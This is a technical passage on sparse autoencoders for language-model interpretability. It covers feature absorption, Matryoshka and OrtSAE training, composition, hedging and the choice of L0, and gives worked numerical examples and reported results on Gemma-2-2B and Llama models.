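To look for absorption in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues needed a concept with known answers, so they chose the first letter of a token. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with a few words and their first letters, then asked it for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the activations that best predicts the letter.

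In one Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, a latent for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A second latent, which fired on variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the first latent usually did, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent usually would.

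Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the language model's preference for the correct letter, and no other latent had a comparable effect. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The language model was evidently using the general "starts with S" direction on this word, and that direction was part of the dictionary's "short" latent.

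The cosine of 0.12 is far below the 0.71 of the worked example because the "short" latent represents much more than a first letter. Suppose the parent has strength 1 and everything specific to the child has strength 8. Separate latents have an L1 of 9. A single latent has an L1 of √65, or 8.06, and its cosine similarity with the parent's direction is 1/8.06, or 0.12. Absorption therefore saves 0.94, compared with 0.59 when both strengths are 1. As the child's own part grows, absorption saves more L1, and a search for closely aligned directions becomes less likely to find it.

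To measure how often absorption occurred, Chanin and colleagues first identified the main latents for each letter. They included an additional latent if it raised the F1 by more than 0.03, to allow for ordinary splitting, such as one latent for a capital L and another for a lowercase l. They then found tokens on which all the main latents were inactive but the probe identified the letter correctly. They counted absorption when one other latent clearly had the largest effect on the language model's answer and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe correctly assigned to the letter.

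They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and the ones they trained for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Allowing more active latents did not solve the problem, because the latents then fired on many tokens that began with other letters. No autoencoder had latents that classified first letters as well as the probes did.

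The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the language model has copied the letter to a later position in the prompt. More importantly, spelling is a single, unusually tidy hierarchy, so the experiments show that absorption happens in language models, but not how often it affects concepts such as deception, where a latent that fails to fire could have worse consequences.

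### Nested dictionaries

The main structural remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues describe it in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They arrange the latents in a fixed order and choose several dictionary sizes, each of which includes all the latents of the smaller sizes. Every one of these nested dictionaries has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents. With x̂ₘ as the reconstruction from the first m latents, the loss is

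the sum of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² over all the chosen sizes m

plus the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents. Versions without TopK or BatchTopK also include an L1 penalty for each size.

The 100 inputs show how this protects the parent. Let the small dictionary contain one latent and the large one contain two. A latent for the parent is the better choice for the small dictionary, because the parent occurs in 25 inputs and the child in only 5. The separate and absorbed dictionaries then have these total squared errors:

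| Dictionary | First latent only | Both latents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Absorbed | 10 | 0 | 10 |

On the five shared inputs, the first latent of the separate dictionary reconstructs the parent but not the child, giving an error of 1 per input. The first latent of the absorbed dictionary is inactive and reconstructs neither concept, giving an error of 2 per input. A standard loss counts only the reconstruction error in the column for both latents, where the dictionaries tie, so sparsity favours absorption. The nested loss also penalises the gap in the parent latent.

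Sparsity still favours absorption under the nested loss, but not by enough to give the absorbed dictionary the lower total loss unless the penalty is strong. With λ at 0.1, the standard loss is 3.0 for the separate dictionary and 2.7 for the absorbed one. The nested loss, with an L1 penalty at both sizes, is 10.5 for the separate dictionary and 14.7 for the absorbed one.

All the nested dictionaries use the same code, so the parent latent cannot be active for the small dictionary and inactive for the large one. Once it fires on the shared inputs, a child latent that also carried the parent's direction would make the large dictionary reconstruct (2, 1) instead of (1, 1). The child latent therefore learns only what the parent latent leaves out, and their directions separate even though no term in the loss compares them.

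This protection works only if some nested dictionary includes the parent latent but not the child latent. If the smallest dictionary contains both, absorption causes no error at any size, and sparsity still favours it.

### Results and costs

Bussmann and colleagues found that standard autoencoders trained on artificial hierarchies absorbed parents into their children, while Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the true directions almost perfectly. They saw a similar difference in a small language model trained on children's stories. A standard autoencoder with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents had these specific latents as well as a general one that still fired on both names.

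The dictionaries trained on Gemma-2-2B have 65,536 latents and five nested sizes, the smallest with 2,048 latents. The following results compare a Matryoshka autoencoder with a standard BatchTopK autoencoder, both averaging 40 active latents.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of latents per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

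The drop in absorption is large for a two-point loss in variance explained. The other main drawback is that training took about 50% longer. The absorption rate of 0.05 could also miss some partial absorption, because it counts only cases in which the main latents do not activate at all.

Bussmann and colleagues also found less overlap between decoder directions in Matryoshka dictionaries, where the average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was substantially lower. In a separate comparison with dictionaries of 36,864 latents, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions, which is the method Levinson describes for finding blends. The second autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka directions, which suggests that the Matryoshka latents shared fewer components.

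Other evidence of better separation is less secure. Bussmann and colleagues reported large gains for Matryoshka autoencoders on two scores that measure whether removing a few latents affects one concept and spares others. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, also reports "dramatically superior performance on feature disentanglement tasks" for Matryoshka autoencoders. But Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, recommends against using either score, having found that both could fall as an autoencoder trained and that one could be negatively correlated with how well an autoencoder had learned known artificial concepts. Chanin's audit did not cover the absorption measure, so it does not weaken the strongest result for Matryoshka autoencoders.

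The artificial benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provides better support, because a Matryoshka autoencoder did best on it. But Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed activations poorly there, and they did worse when very few latents were active, apparently because many latents died. In language models trained only on chess or Othello games, Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka autoencoders had no clear advantage in how well their latents captured the state of the board.

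The benefit also depends on how much weight the small dictionaries receive. When Bussmann and colleagues weighted each reconstruction error by the number of latents that its dictionary added, the language model's predictions from the reconstructed activations improved, but absorption increased. Using three nested sizes instead of five had the same effects. Using ten sizes reduced absorption slightly compared with five, but predictions and interpretability scores were worse.

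Too much weight on the small dictionaries causes hedging, in which a latent mixes in part of a correlated concept because there are too few latents to represent both. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) point out in *Feature Hedging* that hedging makes a parent latent's encoder respond more strongly when a child is present, while absorption makes it respond less. They therefore searched for a weight at which the two effects would cancel. In an artificial example with one parent and three children, giving the small dictionary a quarter of the large one's weight produced almost perfect latents.

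For Gemma-2-2B, they got better results on several tests by giving each nested dictionary about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one, and absorption remained low. But they showed that a single weight cannot always balance every parent and child, since the right value depends on how often the concepts occur together.

Widely available tools nevertheless use Matryoshka training. Gemma Scope 2, the collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses a Matryoshka loss, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026). But in tests on visual data, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* found that both full absorption and a softer, continuous form still damaged the hierarchies that current methods learned.

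A more recent approach builds parent-child links into the autoencoder itself. Cao and Thai (2026), in *Tree SAE*, argue that requiring a child latent to fire only when its parent does isn't enough, because unrelated concepts can meet that condition by chance. Their autoencoder adds a condition on how the parent and child contribute to the reconstruction. It learned parent-child pairs significantly better than existing autoencoders and performed competitively on several standard benchmarks.

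## Concepts that occur together: composition, hedging and the wrong level of sparsity

Absorption depends on one concept always accompanying another, but a latent can also mix concepts that only sometimes occur together. If a dictionary has more latents than it needs, using one for a combination such as "red square" can make the code sparser. This is called composition. If a dictionary has too few latents, it may mix concepts that occur together, which is called hedging. Matryoshka autoencoders do this when their small dictionaries get too much weight. Even a dictionary with exactly one latent per concept can learn blends if too few latents may be active at once.

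### A latent for "red square"

Suppose that "red" and "square" occur independently, each in 10% of inputs, with strength 1 and perpendicular directions. One dictionary has a latent for each concept. Another also has a "red square" latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71), and its "red" latent fires only when the input is red but not square, while its "square" latent fires only when the input is square but not red.

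| Concepts present | Probability | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | L1, two latents | L1, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.18 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.01 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.200 | 0.194 |

An ordinary encoder can produce the second code. If r is the strength of "red" and s the strength of "square", the three latents compute ReLU(r − s), ReLU(s − r) and 1.41 × ReLU(r + s − 1). On a red square these are 0, 0 and 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so sparsity favours the one with the composite, even though the concepts are independent. In that dictionary, the "red" latent is inactive on red squares, which are a tenth of all red things.

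The spare latent could instead represent a concept that the dictionary lacks. With an L1 penalty of weight λ = 0.1, the composite lowers the average loss by about 0.00056, while a latent for a new concept of strength 1 lowers it by 0.90 times the concept's frequency. The composite therefore lowers the loss more unless the new concept occurs more than about once in 1,600 inputs. Under TopK, the composite helps only when the limit is tight. It removes an error when k is 1, because the two-latent dictionary can then represent only one of the two concepts in each red square, but there is no error to remove when k is 2, because both latents can be active.

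The gain also shrinks quickly for rare concepts, because two independent concepts that each occur with probability p coincide with probability p². In the data that Bricken and colleagues used, two concepts as rare as Arabic script would coincide by chance fewer than two times in a million tokens. Composition should therefore mainly affect concepts that are common or that occur together more often than chance.

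For those concepts, it can continue as long as there are spare latents. Dorrell points out that whenever two latents with different directions fire on an input, another latent aligned with that input could reconstruct it just as well with a lower L1. In the limit, every input can have its own latent. Fewer latents are enough if many inputs lie on the same ray, a straight line outwards from the decoder's offset. In the example above there are only three rays, for "red", "square" and both together. If the strengths of "red" and "square" varied independently, nearly every red square would lie on its own ray.

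### Testing for composites

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested for this problem in a network with four known concepts. Every input contained one concept from each of two pairs, as if every object were either red or blue and either square or round. The network represented the four concepts in two dimensions, with each pair as opposite directions along its own axis.

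The autoencoders mostly learned the diagonals between the axes, which correspond to combinations such as "red and square". Only one of the first five runs found any true direction, and changing the learning rate or the strength of the L1 penalty did not reliably help. The combinations were even cleaner when the strengths of the two concepts varied independently. The L1 penalty explains this, because the data are dense. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average penalty is 1 for the true directions and 0.943 for the diagonals, the same values as in the earlier example of concepts that are always present.

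Anders and colleagues acknowledge that when concepts always appear in pairs, the pairs may be the more natural way to describe the data. They therefore ran a version in which 75% of inputs contained a single concept. More autoencoders found the true directions, but some still learned combinations. The L1 penalty alone does not explain those combinations, because the average penalty in this version is lower for the true directions (about 0.63) than for the diagonals (about 0.77). Training may have settled on a worse solution than was available.

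The experiment is also unusually favourable to composites, because it has as many combinations as concepts. With ten colours and ten shapes, there would be 20 concepts but 100 combinations, each much rarer. Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to learn the individual concepts in such cases.

The true concepts in a language model are unknown. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for composite latents by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, a method Levinson later used. The first autoencoder had 49,152 latents and was trained on GPT-2 small. The second had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents. It reconstructed each direction from about four of them and explained 55% of the variance in the directions.

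Leask and colleagues had a language model describe each part by summarising what the latents sharing that meta-latent had in common. The Einstein latent mentioned earlier comes from this experiment, and its parts also included astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check the descriptions, they gave a language model those of one latent's parts and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance.

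The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small autoencoder trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from a small autoencoder and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This supports the idea that large dictionaries partly recombine what small ones contain.

Larger dictionaries also contain new features. In a comparison of dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger one had no counterpart in the smaller with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more. Adding such latents to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction. One of these latents fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3.

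The decompositions are good evidence that latents share parts, but weaker evidence that independent concepts were combined. One part of the latent for rugby was "words starting with R", which looks like absorption because the word "rugby" always starts with R. Similarly, Einstein was always a scientist, so "Einstein" and "scientist" are not independent in the way that "red" and "square" are. The shared parts also leave 45% of the variance unexplained, which suggests that many latents contain something specific to them.

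### Combinations that are concepts in their own right

A latent for a combination can be correct. A red octagon is usually a stop sign, and a network may have a direction for "stop sign" in addition to those for "red" and "octagon". A dictionary with only the two simpler latents would then leave part of the activation unexplained. We can't tell from how often concepts occur together whether the network treats the combination as a unit. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a network has a single correct set of basic concepts, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

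Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They describe many blends as "molecules", which save latents in small dictionaries and are separated into parts in large ones. In the Gemini embeddings, a dictionary with 512 latents had one for the prefix "a" that fired on 96% of inputs beginning with "ab" and 88% of those beginning with "ap". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent fired on only 24% and 34%. New latents represented "ab" and "ap" instead, and each combined a direction specific to its prefix with part of the direction for "a".

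At still larger sizes, the dictionaries recovered the general "a" concept, as the theory predicts, but the number of active latents had also risen, from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest. When every dictionary could use 128 active latents, the general concept no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. The stricter limit on active latents therefore seems to have caused much of the blending.

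Everything that starts with "ab" also starts with "a", so the example involves a hierarchy and doesn't show that larger dictionaries also separate combinations of independent concepts. Peng and colleagues used the latents of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for the basic concepts, so if those latents are composites too, the method would not detect it. They present the account of molecules as an illustration that still needs systematic testing.

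### Hedging when there are too few latents

Hedging has a different cause. When a dictionary is too small to give two related concepts a latent each, blending them can reduce reconstruction error. Chanin and colleagues demonstrate this in *Feature Hedging* with an autoencoder that has a single latent, whose encoder weights equal its decoder direction.

In one of their examples, a parent concept occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with its child in 10%. Both concepts have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. The table gives the squared error for three possible directions of the latent.

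| Direction (parent, child) | Error, parent alone | Error, both present | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), parent only | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| (0.96, 0.29), mostly parent | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.070 |
| (0.71, 0.71), equal parts | 0.50 | 0 | 0.150 |

The second row has the lowest overall error. Tilting the latent slightly towards the child adds a small error to the common case and removes more than half the error from the rarer one. If the parent instead occurs alone in 10% of inputs and with its child in 30%, the best direction is (0.76, 0.65), an almost equal mixture of parent and child.

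A sparsity penalty hardly changes this. Whatever its direction, the latent fires whenever the parent is present, in 40% of inputs, so L0 stays the same. Its average activation rises only from 0.40 to 0.41. With λ at 0.1, the L1 term moves the best direction about a fifth of a degree further towards the child.

Chanin and colleagues then trained autoencoders with a single latent on two concepts, varying how the concepts were related. In each case, the latent mainly represented the first concept.

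| Relation between the concepts | Chance of the second when the first is present / absent | Share of the second concept in the latent | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% / 20% | None | Not needed |
| Second occurs only with first | 20% / 0% | Positive | No improvement |
| Positive correlation | 20% / 10% | Positive | Removes the mixture |
| Negative correlation | 10% / 20% | Negative | No improvement |

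When two concepts are positively correlated, the L1 penalty helps keep them separate, because a latent for the first that includes some of the second also fires weakly when the second occurs alone, which reduces sparsity. The mixture appeared with a penalty weight of 0.001 and disappeared at 0.1. In a hierarchy, the second concept never occurs alone, so mixing the two does not reduce sparsity in this way.

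The negative case depends on the decoder's offset, a fixed vector added to every reconstruction. The second concept has an average strength of 0.2 when the first is absent and 0.1 when it is present, so the offset can add 0.2 on every input and the latent can subtract 0.1 whenever it fires. This lowers the average squared error by about 0.002 compared with the best fixed guess, 0.175. The gain is small, but a stronger penalty does not discourage the subtraction, because subtracting does not make the latent fire more often.

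With two latents, the autoencoder learned both correlated pairs correctly. Hierarchies are harder, because adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption. Dorrell reaches a similar conclusion for larger dictionaries with an L1 penalty. If a dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the best "dog" latent has to include part of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. A concept that varies widely while the "dog" latent is inactive can stay in the reconstruction error without altering that latent.

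To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continued training them, along with copies that had no added latents. If an old latent's direction had included part of a missing concept, that part should shrink once a new latent represents the concept. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the movement within a space spanned by random directions. They used decoder directions because absorption changes a parent latent's encoder weights but not its decoder direction.

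In Gemma-2-2B, hedging declined as dictionaries grew. It was far greater in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but was still present at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. BatchTopK autoencoders hedged more than those with an L1 penalty, which fits the positive-correlation result. In one case, a new latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most had fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

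The measure may also count some composites. If a "red square" latent became a "square" latent once a "red" latent was available, its direction would also move along the "red" latent's direction. But composition doesn't explain why the movement was greatest in the smallest dictionaries, which have the fewest latents to spare for composites.

### Too few active latents

A dictionary with enough latents can still learn mixtures of concepts if too few latents may fire at once. Suppose 10% of inputs are red but not square, 10% are square but not red, and 20% are red squares. The dictionary has two latents, and only one may fire per input (k = 1). If the latents represent "red" and "square" separately, the dictionary loses one concept from every red square, for an average squared error of 0.20. If the "square" latent instead becomes a "red square" latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71), the dictionary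 reconstructs red squares and other red things perfectly. Squares that are not red each have an error of 0.5, so the average falls to 0.05.

With k at 2, the separate dictionary has no error, whereas the mixed one still has an error on squares that are not red. The lower limit makes the wrong dictionary better.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this effect in trained autoencoders. They generated data from five concepts with perpendicular directions, each present in 40% of inputs, so an input contained two concepts on average. The first concept was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five concepts correctly. They then started another autoencoder from this correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from the solution, and the latents for the other four concepts each gained a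 component of the first concept's direction. When the correlations were negative, that component was negative.

Negative correlations could make this a widespread problem, because most concepts in language have little to do with one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

They repeated the experiment with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average. With an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned every concept correctly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, and those for common concepts were the most affected. With an L0 of 18, the autoencoder also learned some mixtures of concepts, but many latents remained correct.

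At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true directions. Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction quality against L0, and the correct dictionary would score worse on such a plot below the true L0. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained autoencoders explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one, although their latents barely resembled the true concepts.

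When training began with a strict limit of 2 and relaxed it to 11, many latents remained wrong. When the limit instead fell from 20 to 11, the autoencoder learned the correct concepts. A dictionary learned under too strict a limit may be a local optimum that training cannot easily leave.

### Finding the right L0

Nobody knows how many concepts are present in a language model's activation, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating the right L0 from how strongly inputs align with latents that should be unrelated to them. In a correct dictionary, most latents are unrelated to a given input, so the input's dot products with their decoder directions should be close to zero. Latents that mix many concepts will align with more inputs by accident.

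For a batch of b inputs, the method subtracts the decoder's offset from each input and computes the dot product of the result with every decoder direction. It then sorts all the dot products from highest to lowest and takes the one at position n × b. n should be well above any plausible L0, so that this value comes from latents that should be inactive. Researchers train autoencoders with a range of L0s and look for the L0 that makes this value smallest. In the artificial data with 50 concepts, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11.

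The researchers applied the method to autoencoders with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The measure rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. The latents were also most useful at roughly this L0 for sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier performs using only a few latents. The tests covered more than 100 classification tasks. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most use too few active latents.

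That conclusion gives better support for avoiding very low L0 than for choosing a precise target. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the measure was nearly flat above an L0 of 200, so its minimum was little help in choosing a value. In another layer, at an L0 of 750, some latents appeared to have become cleaner and others more mixed. The best level of activity may therefore differ between latents, and a single average cannot reflect that. JumpReLU autoencoders, which have a separate threshold for each latent, performed better than BatchTopK autoencoders at high L0. On the artificial data, their L0 stayed near the correct value over a wide range of penalty strengths.

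Hedging can continue at any L0 if the dictionary has too few latents. In the artificial experiments, every concept had a latent available, but a language model probably has more concepts than the dictionary has latents, so some active concepts have none.

### What more sparsity changes

A stronger penalty favors composition more. With λ at 0.1, the "red square" latent is a better use of capacity than a latent for any missing concept that occurs less than about once in 1,600 inputs. Raising λ to 0.5 moves that threshold to about once in 240. A tighter limit on active latents has a similar effect, because a composite then reduces reconstruction error as well. It can also make an autoencoder mix correlated concepts even when the dictionary is large enough to separate them.

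When hedging comes from a shortage of latents, a stronger L1 penalty can remove it if the concepts are positively correlated but also occur separately. It does not help when one concept occurs only with the other, or when the two are negatively correlated. In Gemma-2-2B, a very low L0 increased hedging in BatchTopK autoencoders, but much less than a small dictionary did.

The remedies also conflict. A larger dictionary reduces hedging, but its extra latents can be used for composites and absorption. Levinson therefore keeps the dictionary the same size and penalizes latents that a second autoencoder can easily reconstruct. Allowing more latents to fire weakens the incentive to form composites, but in the artificial data, an L0 above the true number of concepts also produced mixtures.

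## Penalties on aligned directions

The standard loss has no term that rises when decoder directions align, so an orthogonality penalty adds one. This penalizes duplicates, absorption and composition. The penalty should make concepts more distinct if the network represents different concepts in nearly orthogonal directions, but there is evidence that networks often do not.

### A penalty on each latent's nearest neighbour

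Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalise each latent according to its closest neighbour. At every training step, they divide the latents at random into chunks of 8,192. For each latent i, they find the largest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any other in the same chunk, and square it:

pᵢ = (the largest cosine similarity of dᵢ and dⱼ, over all j ≠ i in the chunk)²

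The penalty is the average of pᵢ over all latents. The training loss is the loss of a BatchTopK autoencoder plus 0.25 times this penalty.

Chunks reduce the amount of computation. A dictionary of 65,536 latents has about 2.1 billion pairs, but splitting it into eight chunks leaves only 268 million to compare. Any two latents still share a chunk on about one step in eight, or some 30,000 times over a full training run.

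In the earlier example of absorption, the parent latent has the direction (1, 0) and the child latent has the direction (0.71, 0.71), so pᵢ is 0.5 for both. In the separate dictionary, pᵢ is 0 for both latents. Adding a "red square" latent to "red" and "square" gives all three latents a pᵢ of 0.5. Latents that are exact copies of each other have a pᵢ of 1.

The OrtSAE penalty uses the largest similarity, so it is sensitive to duplicates, unlike the average over all pairs in CBM-Bench. If half of a random dictionary of 8,192 directions became copies of the other half, the penalty would rise from about 0.03 to 1.

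The penalty pushes two directions apart most strongly when they are partly aligned, at an angle of 45 degrees (a cosine of 0.71). This is because the penalty is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between them, and it falls at a rate of sin 2θ as the angle widens. The rate is zero for exact copies, but any slight difference between them is enough for training to start separating them.

Weakly aligned latents are harder to correct. The latent for "short" that absorbed part of "starts with S" had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for that letter. Between two latents, that similarity would give a pᵢ of 0.014. A latent that blends nine perpendicular concepts equally has a similarity of 0.33 with each and a pᵢ of 0.11, compared with 0.5 for a blend of two. Levinson therefore penalises latents that a few shared components can reconstruct, whatever their similarity to any single neighbour.

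The penalty should prevent absorption more easily when the child concept is rare. An aligned pair adds the same amount to the penalty whether its latents fire often or rarely, because the penalty is an average over latents. The sparsity saved by absorption, however, is proportional to how often the child concept occurs.

### Results on two language models

Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens. The table gives their results for layer 20 of each language model, with an average of 70 active latents. Composition is the share of variance in the decoder directions that a second, smaller autoencoder can explain. Leask and colleagues introduced this test.

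| Language model and autoencoder | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Composition | Absorption | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.371 | 0.784 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 | 0.811 |
| Gemma-2-2B, OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3-8B, ReLU | 0.517 | 0.413 | 0.490 | 0.704 |
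| Llama-3-8B, BatchTopK | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3-8B, Matryoshka | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 | 0.722 |
| Llama-3-8B, OrtSAE | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 | 0.762 |

OrtSAE had about two thirds lower nearest-neighbour cosine and less than half the absorption of BatchTopK, while explaining less than a percentage point less variance. Its latents were about as easy to describe in an automated test as BatchTopK's, and it did somewhat better at removing one concept.

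The drop in absorption is the most informative of these results because absorption depends on which latents fire on actual words. The first two measures use only the decoder directions, which the penalty changes directly. Unrelated directions would also have a low composition score, though not zero. The second autoencoder had a quarter as many latents as the first, so it could explain about 25% of the variance in any set of directions by copying a quarter of them. OrtSAE's score of 0.340 is not far above that.

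The small loss of explained variance is only weak evidence that the new directions are correct, because explained variance was a poor measure of how well true concepts were recovered in artificial data.

Lower alignment does not always mean less absorption. On Gemma-2-2B, OrtSAE had a lower nearest-neighbour cosine than Matryoshka but about six times as much absorption. A Matryoshka loss penalises the gap in a parent latent wherever it occurs, whereas OrtSAE penalises absorption only through the alignment it produces. In cases like "short", that alignment may be no greater than the cosine of 0.112 that remains between typical neighbours.

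OrtSAE, however, reconstructs activations better than Matryoshka and trains slightly faster. When Korznikov and colleagues computed the penalty on every fifth step, at five times the weight, training took 11% longer than for BatchTopK, compared with 15% for Matryoshka. Using 64 chunks instead of eight reduced the extra time to 4%. But smaller chunks contain fewer of a latent's close neighbours. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the nearest-neighbour cosine rose from about 0.10 with four chunks to 0.20 with 64, and absorption and composition rose slightly.

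Comparing individual latents shows what the penalty changes. One BatchTopK latent fired only on the word "Queen", and its direction was close to a combination of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general. Another BatchTopK latent, for "jaw", combined OrtSAE latents for "jaw", the mouth, and the token "aw". These look like cases of absorption. Korznikov and colleagues selected latents that decomposed almost perfectly, so the examples do not show how common such cases are.

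### What "9% more distinct features" measures

According to its abstract in the ICLR 2026 programme, *OrtSAE* discovers "9% more distinct features". This figure comes from comparing one OrtSAE dictionary with one BatchTopK dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues called a latent unique if its cosine similarity with every latent in the other dictionary was below 0.2. By this definition, 9% of the OrtSAE latents (about 5,900) and 1.5% of the BatchTopK latents (about 1,000) were unique.

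The figure is therefore the share of OrtSAE latents with no counterpart in the other dictionary. It does not mean that OrtSAE represented 9% more concepts. A latent with a random direction would nearly always count as unique, since its closest match among 65,536 others would typically have a similarity of about 0.09. Paulo and Belrose also found that separate training runs of the same method can learn different latents. Comparing two BatchTopK runs would therefore help show how much of the difference comes from the penalty.

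### How far apart directions can be

When directions outnumber dimensions, the Welch bound limits how close they can come to all being perpendicular. For N directions of length 1 in n dimensions, the squared cosines of all pairs, including each direction with itself, add up to at least N²/n. Subtracting the N self-comparisons and dividing by the N(N − 1) remaining pairs gives an average squared cosine of at least

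(N − n) / (n(N − 1))

The largest cosine, ignoring its sign, cannot be lower than the square root of this. For a pentagon, with five directions in two dimensions, the bound is 0.61, and the actual largest value is 0.81, between directions that point almost opposite ways. For 65,536 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the bound is about 0.02.

The OrtSAE penalty has removed most of the alignment that exceeds chance. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√2,304, or 0.021, so separating them further would gain almost nothing on average. Each direction's nearest neighbour has a higher cosine, about 0.09, because it is the closest of 65,535 others. OrtSAE's value of 0.112 is only slightly above that. In Llama-3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the nearest-neighbour cosine would be about 0.07 for random directions, compared with 0.107 for OrtSAE.

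Separation on this scale is still too weak to guarantee that each activation has only one sparse code. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, use a standard condition for that guarantee. If the largest cosine, ignoring sign, is below

1 / (2K − 1)

then no two codes with at most K active latents produce the same activation, and minimising L1 finds the right one. With 70 active latents, the largest cosine would have to be below 0.007, which the Welch bound rules out for a dictionary of this size. Even a dictionary that reached the bound would have the guarantee for at most 24 active latents. The condition is stricter than necessary, since random directions almost always give unique codes for far larger K. But a more orthogonal dictionary does not secure uniqueness on its own at the levels of sparsity in common use.

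Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, propose a much looser standard. They call a dictionary quasi-orthogonal to degree ε if no two directions have a cosine above ε in absolute value. From a theorem about random projections, they derive

ε = √(20 ln N / n)

which is about 0.31 for the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries. They found that existing sparse autoencoders often exceed their limit, and conclude that the decoders are unreliable.

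That conclusion assumes that the network uses a set of directions with this much separation, but the theorem shows only that such a set exists. A dictionary can also exceed the limit because of one closely aligned pair, even if its other directions are well separated.

### Comparing encoders with decoders

A different penalty compares each latent's encoder weights with the decoder directions of the others. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses it in an autoencoder with two levels. The top level has latents for general concepts such as "dog", and each of these latents has its own small autoencoder for specific cases such as "corgi". The small autoencoder runs only when its general latent is active.

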